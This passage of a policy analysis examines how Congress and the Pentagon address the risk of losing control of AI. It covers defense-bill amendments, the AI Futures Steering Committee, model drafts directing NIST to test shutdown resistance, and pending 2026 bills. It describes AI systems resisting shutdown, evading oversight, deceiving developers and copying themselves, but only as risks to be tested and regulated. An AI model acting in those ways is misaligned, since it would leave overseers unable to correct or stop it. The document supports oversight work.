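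Jacobs's first two amendments would change a section that updates Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The policy requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues recount that Congress has written requirements about this directive into three defense acts in a row. The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the policy, and the fiscal 2025 act required yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The fiscal 2026 act required written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the policy. All three provisions require the Pentagon to share information, but none limits what it may build.

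Khanna and Jacobs chose a slower route by offering amendments to the bill. The Pentagon could start work on the committee's directives in June, but the amendments can bind it only if they are still in the bill when it becomes law. The House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America’s Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced in July that the House had passed its bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with one that only the Senate committee had approved in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

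### Amendments that named loss of control

Other members wanted the House to go further when the bill reached the floor. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee 2026), Representative Valerie Foushee proposed ordering the Defense Secretary to review the catastrophic risks of the Pentagon's use of advanced AI. The review would explicitly cover loss of control, including systems that "resist shutdown or evade oversight" and that people cannot reliably contain. It would also cover gaps in the means of overriding AI agents or shutting them off.

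The Secretary would have 180 days to report to Congress and another 30 to publish an unclassified summary. Within a year of enactment, he would have to issue a regulation with criteria and tests for deciding whether a system poses an unacceptable risk to human control. Companies could respond before a decision became final, and the department would reconsider each decision at least every two years.

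The second half of Foushee's amendment would ban spending on any system that failed this test, and on advanced AI that could, through foreseeable use or modification, resist shutdown, seriously deceive the people in charge of it or copy itself without permission. An attempt to resist shutdown would count even if it failed. The definition of advanced AI starts at systems trained with more than 10²³ calculations, a level the largest language models had passed by 2020. On a strict reading, the ban might cover most of the leading models that the Pentagon now uses. A member willing to order a review could easily have objected to a ban that broad.

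In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman 2026), Representative Brad Sherman proposed widening a definition in the bill to include AI that might cause "widespread loss of human oversight or control" and AI that shows signs of avoiding shutdown. He also included signs of self-awareness and "ambition", which would be much harder to test for. A definition does not require anyone to act, so its effect would depend entirely on the section that used it.

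Representative Harrigan, who sponsored the military lending directive, also proposed a third amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026). It would make the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for preparing the department for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Preparing for AGI could include keeping control of it, but an official could equally take it to mean getting AGI before China does.

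All three amendments needed approval from the House Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee proposed to allow 312 floor amendments. Foushee's was number 1143, so at most about 27% of those submitted could have reached the floor under that proposal. The House rejected the proposed terms by 198 votes to 224 on June 30, then passed the bill in July. It is unclear whether any of the three got a vote, so there is no basis for citing them as positions the House adopted. For now, the Pentagon can conclude from them only that a few members are interested.

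### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress had already enacted a requirement related to AI control. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense act ordered the Defense Secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. Rounds (2025), in *S. 2604*, had proposed a similar committee on artificial general intelligence with the same deadline. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported in December that House and Senate negotiators had included the Section 1535 committee in their compromise bill.

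The membership is very senior. The Pentagon's deputy secretary leads the committee jointly with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's heads of research, purchasing, intelligence and finance. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives them a great deal to do:

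- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that now exists, including AGI;
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI;
- study how adversaries may use advanced AI and how to defend against it;
- work out what such systems would mean for the Pentagon's networks and commanders;
- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with an estimate of the money and people it would take.

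The last of these includes requirements on control. The strategy must include guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". It must also assess people's ability to override AI through technical, policy or other means. The law does not use the phrase "loss of control", but a proper assessment of an override has to consider whether an AI system might get around it.

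The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027 and publish the unclassified part. Depending on when the committee started, it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. It expires at the end of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, so the Pentagon has to draw both from its existing resources.

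The committee may not have started work. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it existed or had met, and none had appeared by early December, eight months after the deadline. The Pentagon does not have to announce the committee's creation, so its members may be meeting privately. The report will be better evidence, because the law requires the Pentagon to publish part of it. The catastrophe law sets no deadline for its strategy, but Congress will know on February 1 whether the Pentagon has delivered this report.

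Congress made another part of the same act easier to monitor. It ordered a team from across the Pentagon to write a standard method by June 2027 for assessing AI models, and required a briefing within 30 days of each major milestone. The act requires no such briefings on the steering committee, so members of Congress have to ask for them. But the team has until January 2028 to finish assessing the Pentagon's major AI systems, and the definition of a major system excludes those that are still in research or have fewer than 500 users a year. The excluded systems are arguably at the frontier of the Pentagon's work, where a loss of control might first occur.

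### Senator Banks's letter

Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the steering committee in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated March 3, 2026, four weeks before the Pentagon's deadline to create the committee. The letter was a non-binding signal meant to enforce a legal requirement. The law sets no penalty for a late or idle committee, so officials deciding how much effort to put into it might reasonably have assumed that nobody in Congress would check. After the letter, they knew that at least one senator was interested.

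The letter also narrows the subject, since all six of its suggested areas of focus concern competition with China. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) reprints the letter in full. The areas include the progress and security practices of Chinese AI developers, ways China might sabotage American AI, and how to detect AI projects hidden in secret data centers. Banks also wanted the steering committee to tell the intelligence agencies which of these questions mattered most.

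Banks comes closest to discussing loss of control when he asks whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself very quickly. But his concern is whether this could give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would know if China was close. He does not mention the duty to assess whether people can override AI. The Pentagon could therefore brief his staff thoroughly on China without discussing how US commanders would shut down their own AI systems.

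His 60-day deadline passed on May 2. There is no public reply, though a staff-level briefing could have taken place without one. No public evidence shows whether the letter made any difference. A briefing would count only as a reply, the lowest of the four levels of response.

### Nuclear weapons

Congress's plainest statement on human control concerns nuclear weapons. The fiscal 2025 defense act, which President Biden signed in December 2024, includes a non-binding statement of policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. Those safeguards include the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a President's decision to use the weapons.

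The Pentagon had already adopted this aim in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, where it committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should control that decision. No change in practice has become public since the act passed, although much of the practice is secret.

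The nuclear statement is therefore weak evidence about whether such text can change what a reluctant agency does. It could matter more if a future Defense Secretary wanted to automate part of the process, because officials who objected could cite a policy that both chambers and a President had approved. Such a dispute would test the statement's influence, but none is known to have occurred.

### A race, in the Pentagon's words

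On the rest of AI, Congress has written only a few lines about control, and the Pentagon's leaders mainly want speed. Hegseth set out their priorities in an AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026, three weeks after the President signed the law creating the steering committee. The memo describes military AI in its opening lines as "a race" and promises to make American forces "more lethal and efficient" (Department of War, 2026). (Department of War has been the Pentagon's secondary name since an executive order in September 2025.)

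Basumallik and colleagues quote a later line in which Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and they expect that a loss of control would come from a failure of alignment. Hegseth may instead have meant agreement among the Pentagon's many offices. On either reading, he was telling staff to accept more risk in order to move faster.

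One section of the fiscal 2026 act, by contrast, orders the department to write security requirements for companies that supply AI, and to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing risks to national security. Staff who had read Hegseth's memo would know which of the two he expected to matter more. As Basumallik and colleagues argue, Congress may have to keep checking that the comparison is serious.

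The White House is pushing in the same direction. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. The White House would probably not object much to a briefing on how people could override AI, but it would almost certainly resist a requirement that delayed new models until they passed tests of human control.

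Officials have repeated the message to Congress. In May, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Pentagon's AI office that one AI effort worked and the question now was how to extend it to more than three million users. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "It's AI-first with everything we do", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. The House committee then used the phrase "AI-first force" in its directive on AI agents.

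Staffing is better evidence of priorities than speeches are. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports a GAO finding that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Specialists are hard to hire, so the vacancies do not prove that leaders wanted the posts empty. But three people would struggle to oversee AI across a department that plans to give it to millions.

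Hegseth's own projects have moved faster. In early October 2026 he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that two months later officials had an internal memo setting near-term deadlines for it. In November the Pentagon also renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, adopting the President's term for AI. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the mission stayed the same. Writing a memo and renaming an office take little effort, and a new command may take years to build. Still, there is public evidence that the Pentagon is acting on the Secretary's proposal, but none yet that it has obeyed the law on the steering committee.

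Some people in national security do worry that humans will lose control of AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reports on a September survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. Worried people may be more likely to respond, so the survey cannot show how common the view is. But some officials have told GAO that congressional instructions funded projects they already wanted. A directive on human control might do the same for officials who already want to work on it, even if it did not change Hegseth's mind.

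## What the evidence implies for writing loss of control into legislation

Suppose a member of Congress wants the government to find out whether advanced AI systems resist shutdown. Resisting shutdown is only one part of loss of control, but an agency can test for it and count the results. The member could make the request to NIST, which houses the federal AI testing center, in at least six ways. The wording here is illustrative.

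1. A finding: "Some advanced AI systems have resisted attempts to shut them down."
2. A sense-of-Congress clause: "It is the sense of Congress that the Director of NIST should test whether advanced AI systems resist shutdown."
3. A report directive with a deadline: "The Committee directs the Director of NIST to test whether advanced AI systems resist shutdown, and to report the results by September 30, 2027."
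4. A sum in an explanatory statement: "The agreement provides no less than $5,000,000 for testing whether advanced AI systems resist shutdown."
5. The same sum, incorporated by reference: the statement lists the $5,000,000 in a table, and the appropriations act orders NIST to spend the money as the table specifies.
6. A statutory duty with money and a named official: "The Director of NIST shall test each year whether advanced AI systems resist shutdown, and shall publish the results by September 30. There is appropriated $5,000,000 a year for this purpose."

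The expectations in the table are judgments based on past cases, and they assume that the White House does not object.

| Draft | Response to expect | Confidence | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | None by itself | Fairly high | Low, if a suitable bill is already moving |
| Sense of Congress | At most a reply | Low | Low, but both chambers must accept the wording |
| Report directive | A document, perhaps late or thin | Fairly high | Very low: a member's request and the chair's consent |
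| Sum in an explanatory statement | Money spent | Moderate | Medium: the money has to come from something else |
| Sum incorporated by reference | Money spent | Fairly high | Higher: NIST and the White House lose flexibility |
| Statutory duty | A document and money spent | Fairly high, but low for a lasting priority | Highest: Congress must enact a new duty and pay for it |

If the White House objects, even the last two drafts are much less likely to produce anything more than a document, because the budget office may withhold the money.

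A finding does not direct anyone to act, so it is more useful alongside a duty, which it can help officials and judges interpret. For example, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2024 followed a section of findings and a sense of Congress with one establishing an AI safety review office. NIST would probably pay more attention to a sense-of-Congress clause while a bill requiring the tests was advancing.

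The directive is the option most worth the effort for a member who wants a document like the assessment of unidentified objects. But it doesn't fund new tests, so NIST could respond by summarizing ones that AI companies have already published.

Money is more likely to produce testing, judging by NIH's grants for rare diseases and NOAA's research on reflecting sunlight. However, $5 million is half of what the testing center reportedly receives, so appropriators would have to raise the center's funding ceiling or accept cuts to its other work. Incorporating the sum by reference would stop NIST from spending it on something else, but it would not improve the tests.

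The statutory duty depends on having funding, a deadline, and dedicated staff. NASA lacked the money to find smaller asteroids, Homeland Security had no deadline for its catastrophe strategy, and the Pentagon's AI steering committee got no dedicated staff or budget. Even a law that avoids these mistakes can't make officials care about loss of control, so it is doubtful that the subject would become a lasting priority.

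None of the six drafts gives NIST a right to test anything. A committee cannot use report language to order a company to hand over a model, and even the statutory duty would need another clause requiring developers to give NIST access. Without that clause, the companies most worried about the results could decline to take part.

### Wording that makes neglect visible

In the compliance model, an agency is more likely to obey when others can easily see that it hasn't. The third draft is too loose for that. At no extra political cost, or very little, the committee could write this instead:

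> The Committee directs the Director of NIST to test at least five advanced AI systems, including two unreleased systems, for resistance to shutdown. By September 30, 2027, the Director shall publish the test methods, the number of trials and the share of trials in which each system resisted, and shall name any developer that refused access. "Resistance to shutdown" means any action by which an AI system prevents, delays or evades an authorized instruction to stop, including by altering the means of shutdown, copying itself or misleading its operator.

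The draft names the head of NIST because the testing center had three leaders in 2026 and still lacks a permanent one. If it named the center's director instead, NIST could blame a missed deadline on the vacancy.

A calendar date is safer than a deadline that depends on something else, like the one for FEMA's catastrophe exercise.

Publication lets people outside the committee check the work, which has been harder since the center stopped publishing its research. A company could object to publishing its results, and report language would not override a confidentiality agreement. In that case the Director could at least publish totals without naming the systems.

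The committee should also plan a hearing for the weeks after the deadline and announce it in its report, which it can do without the other chamber's agreement. The Director would then know in advance that he would have to explain in public what the results were, or why there were none. A new chair could cancel the hearing, so outside groups would also have to keep track of the date.

The definition prevents NIST from responding with work it already does. Without a definition, even "loss of control" is ambiguous, because a company also loses control of a model when thieves copy it. NIST could then honestly report on model theft without ever trying to switch a system off.

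Borrowing a definition from another bill can also cause problems. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count as a safety incident, but not if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. That exception makes sense for incident reports, because otherwise developers would have an incentive not to look for deception. But a testing mandate that used the same definition would exclude the results Congress wanted.

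Precise wording in a law cannot make up for the lack of a measurement method. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns, in a critique of a proposed federal framework, that the metrics the framework needs for loss of control do not yet exist. The critique also objects to reducing years of work to single sentences. Simple shutdown tests are easier than measuring loss of control as a whole, but a careful committee might still ask NIST for its methods six months before the results. It could then ask outside researchers whether the tests were any good while NIST still had time to change them.

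### Does soft language help or get in the way?

People who favor non-binding language argue first that anything else is hard to pass. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported in September 2026 that senators were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported the same month that the negotiators still disagreed about how far to go. Stronger proposals have worse prospects. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, which *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described as unlikely to pass. A committee can issue a directive while these negotiations continue.

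Supporters also argue that non-binding language gives legislators a shared vocabulary and prepares them to write a law. The request for an assessment of unidentified objects led to a statute, as did the early requests on asteroids. On AI, the vocabulary has come mostly from draft laws. "Loss of control" appears in two major House bills, but none of the 13 AI directives counted earlier from the House Armed Services Committee was mainly about human control.

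There is some evidence that non-binding statements from outside Congress can prompt legislation. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. George Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to that request. The bill would have the testing center track AI systems' ability to develop their successors. But Whitesides had already persuaded the House Science Committee in June to give the center much the same task, so the employees may have given him a better argument for something he already wanted.

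Opponents worry that legislators will take credit for a paragraph of report language and do nothing more. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary transparency from AI companies will keep falling short without binding federal standards. The letter was about companies, but the argument applies to report language too. A committee that has asked for a study of AI shutdown can tell voters it is addressing the problem, even if no company has to change anything.

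They also fear that weak measures will use up the political opportunity for strong ones. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill the AI company Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could forestall stronger regulation later. The risk is greater with a weak statute than with a weak committee report, because a statute can override state laws and is hard to amend. Report language can do neither of these things to later legislation, since it has no power over state law and settles little that Congress might later want to change.

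Non-binding promises can nevertheless replace binding text. At the House Science Committee's June meeting on H.R. 9363, the bill to write the testing center into law, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the center's authorized funding from $20 million to $100 million a year, calling the lower figure "insufficient". Roll Call reports that the committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported an increase and promised to work with the sponsors on the right number, and that Obernolte withdrew the amendment. The bill left the committee with the $20 million. Obernolte gave up a recorded decision on the increase, though he may have lost nothing, since he said himself that nobody yet knew the right amount.

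Whether non-binding language does harm depends largely on whether its sponsor could have passed a binding provision instead. If a law lacks the votes, a good directive does little harm and may produce evidence that helps to win them. If a chair offers report language in return for dropping an amendment that would probably pass, the sponsor should refuse. No study has measured how often either happens. Committees write more instructions when they cannot legislate, which suggests that gridlock usually comes before the non-binding language, but members could still try less hard to pass a law afterward.

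A directive can reduce this risk if the committee uses it to require the Director to list any tests that NIST could not run for lack of money, staff or legal power, and to draft statutory text that would fix the problem. The list would be useful to someone trying to pass a law because it would be the agency's own admission that it could not do what Congress asked.

### Where the 2026 bills put loss of control

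The main AI bills, none of which is law, differ in whether they mention loss of control and whether they would require anyone to address it.

| Bill | Latest known step | Where it addresses loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June | Nowhere by name; some duties come close |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | Definitions |
| FRONTIER Act | July bill, since revised by one of its two sponsors | Definitions that support duties on companies, in the July version |
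| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on December 3 | Possibly through its licensing rules |
| SAFE AI Act | Sponsors published a discussion draft on December 2 | Operative powers over human oversight |

H.R. 9363 has the broadest recorded support but contains the least about loss of control. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) directs the center to evaluate security, reduce misuse, and examine risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lets the director study other AI systems and matters he considers relevant, so he could test whether models resist shutdown. But he could instead spend all five years before the law expired on stolen models and jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its safeguards).

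The House Science Committee added three tasks by voice vote, according to its summary of the meeting. The amendments cover standards for AI agents, interpretability research, and trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Each could support work on loss of control, but none requires it.

The bill does name a responsible official and set dates. The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish the center and three months to appoint its director, and would have to report to Congress each year on the center's budget, goals and metrics. But the bill only says that the director "may" publish evaluations, and the director could not release information supplied by a company without that company's consent. The center would also have no power to regulate. A member of Congress could improve the bill by changing "may" to "shall" and adding the definition of resistance to shutdown. Appropriators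 would still have to provide the $20 million a year.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), drafted by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, includes "loss of control" of an advanced model in its definition of a "critical safety incident". Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models "evading control", but only if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The draft's definitions section does not define loss of control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an incident need not cause harm, and that the draft leaves out models that deceive their developers.

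The draft also shows that a broad statute can draw opposition from many sides. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that praised the draft's attention to loss of control, opposed overriding state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

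In July, the same two sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which added deception of a model's developer to the list of incidents. The bill still didn't define loss of control, but here the list mattered because large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for identifying and responding to such incidents. Without a definition, each developer would have plenty of room to decide what counted as loss of control. If an AI agent ignored a stop command for an hour, a company might report it or call it a software fault.

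The July bill gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue the main rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill created this position only in a definition. The earlier draft had a full section establishing the testing center, with special hiring powers and $100 million a year for three years. Past cases suggest that dropping these provisions was a mistake, because agencies seldom build a program without money, even with a clear deadline.

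Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the least prescriptive of the three leading proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Schiff has written about developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", so loss of control is clearly one of his reasons for the bill. A licensing system could address that danger well if applicants had to show that people can reliably shut their models down. Without that requirement, officials could approve a model after checking only whether it helps people make weapons.

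The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. That would solve the access problem in all six drafts. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision under which the testing center could make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast capabilities grow.

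But the provision only allows the center to impose these requirements, so a center whose leaders answer to a reluctant White House could leave the power unused without breaking the law. Congress could make that harder by requiring the center to set a minimum level of oversight by a fixed date or publish its reasons for deciding that none was needed. Most of the bill's measures would also not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

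A narrower bill comes closest to addressing the concern about shutdown. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring AI companies to build in a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). A switch is only useful if it works on a system that is trying to avoid it, so the bill would be stronger if it also required the tests in the sixth draft.

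Any of these bills that has not passed by January 3, 2027 will die with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress under a Republican president who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. If gridlock is also high, committees will probably write more instructions, as they have before. Advocates may therefore find it easier to get loss of control into committee reports in 2027, while the White House gives agencies less reason to act on them.
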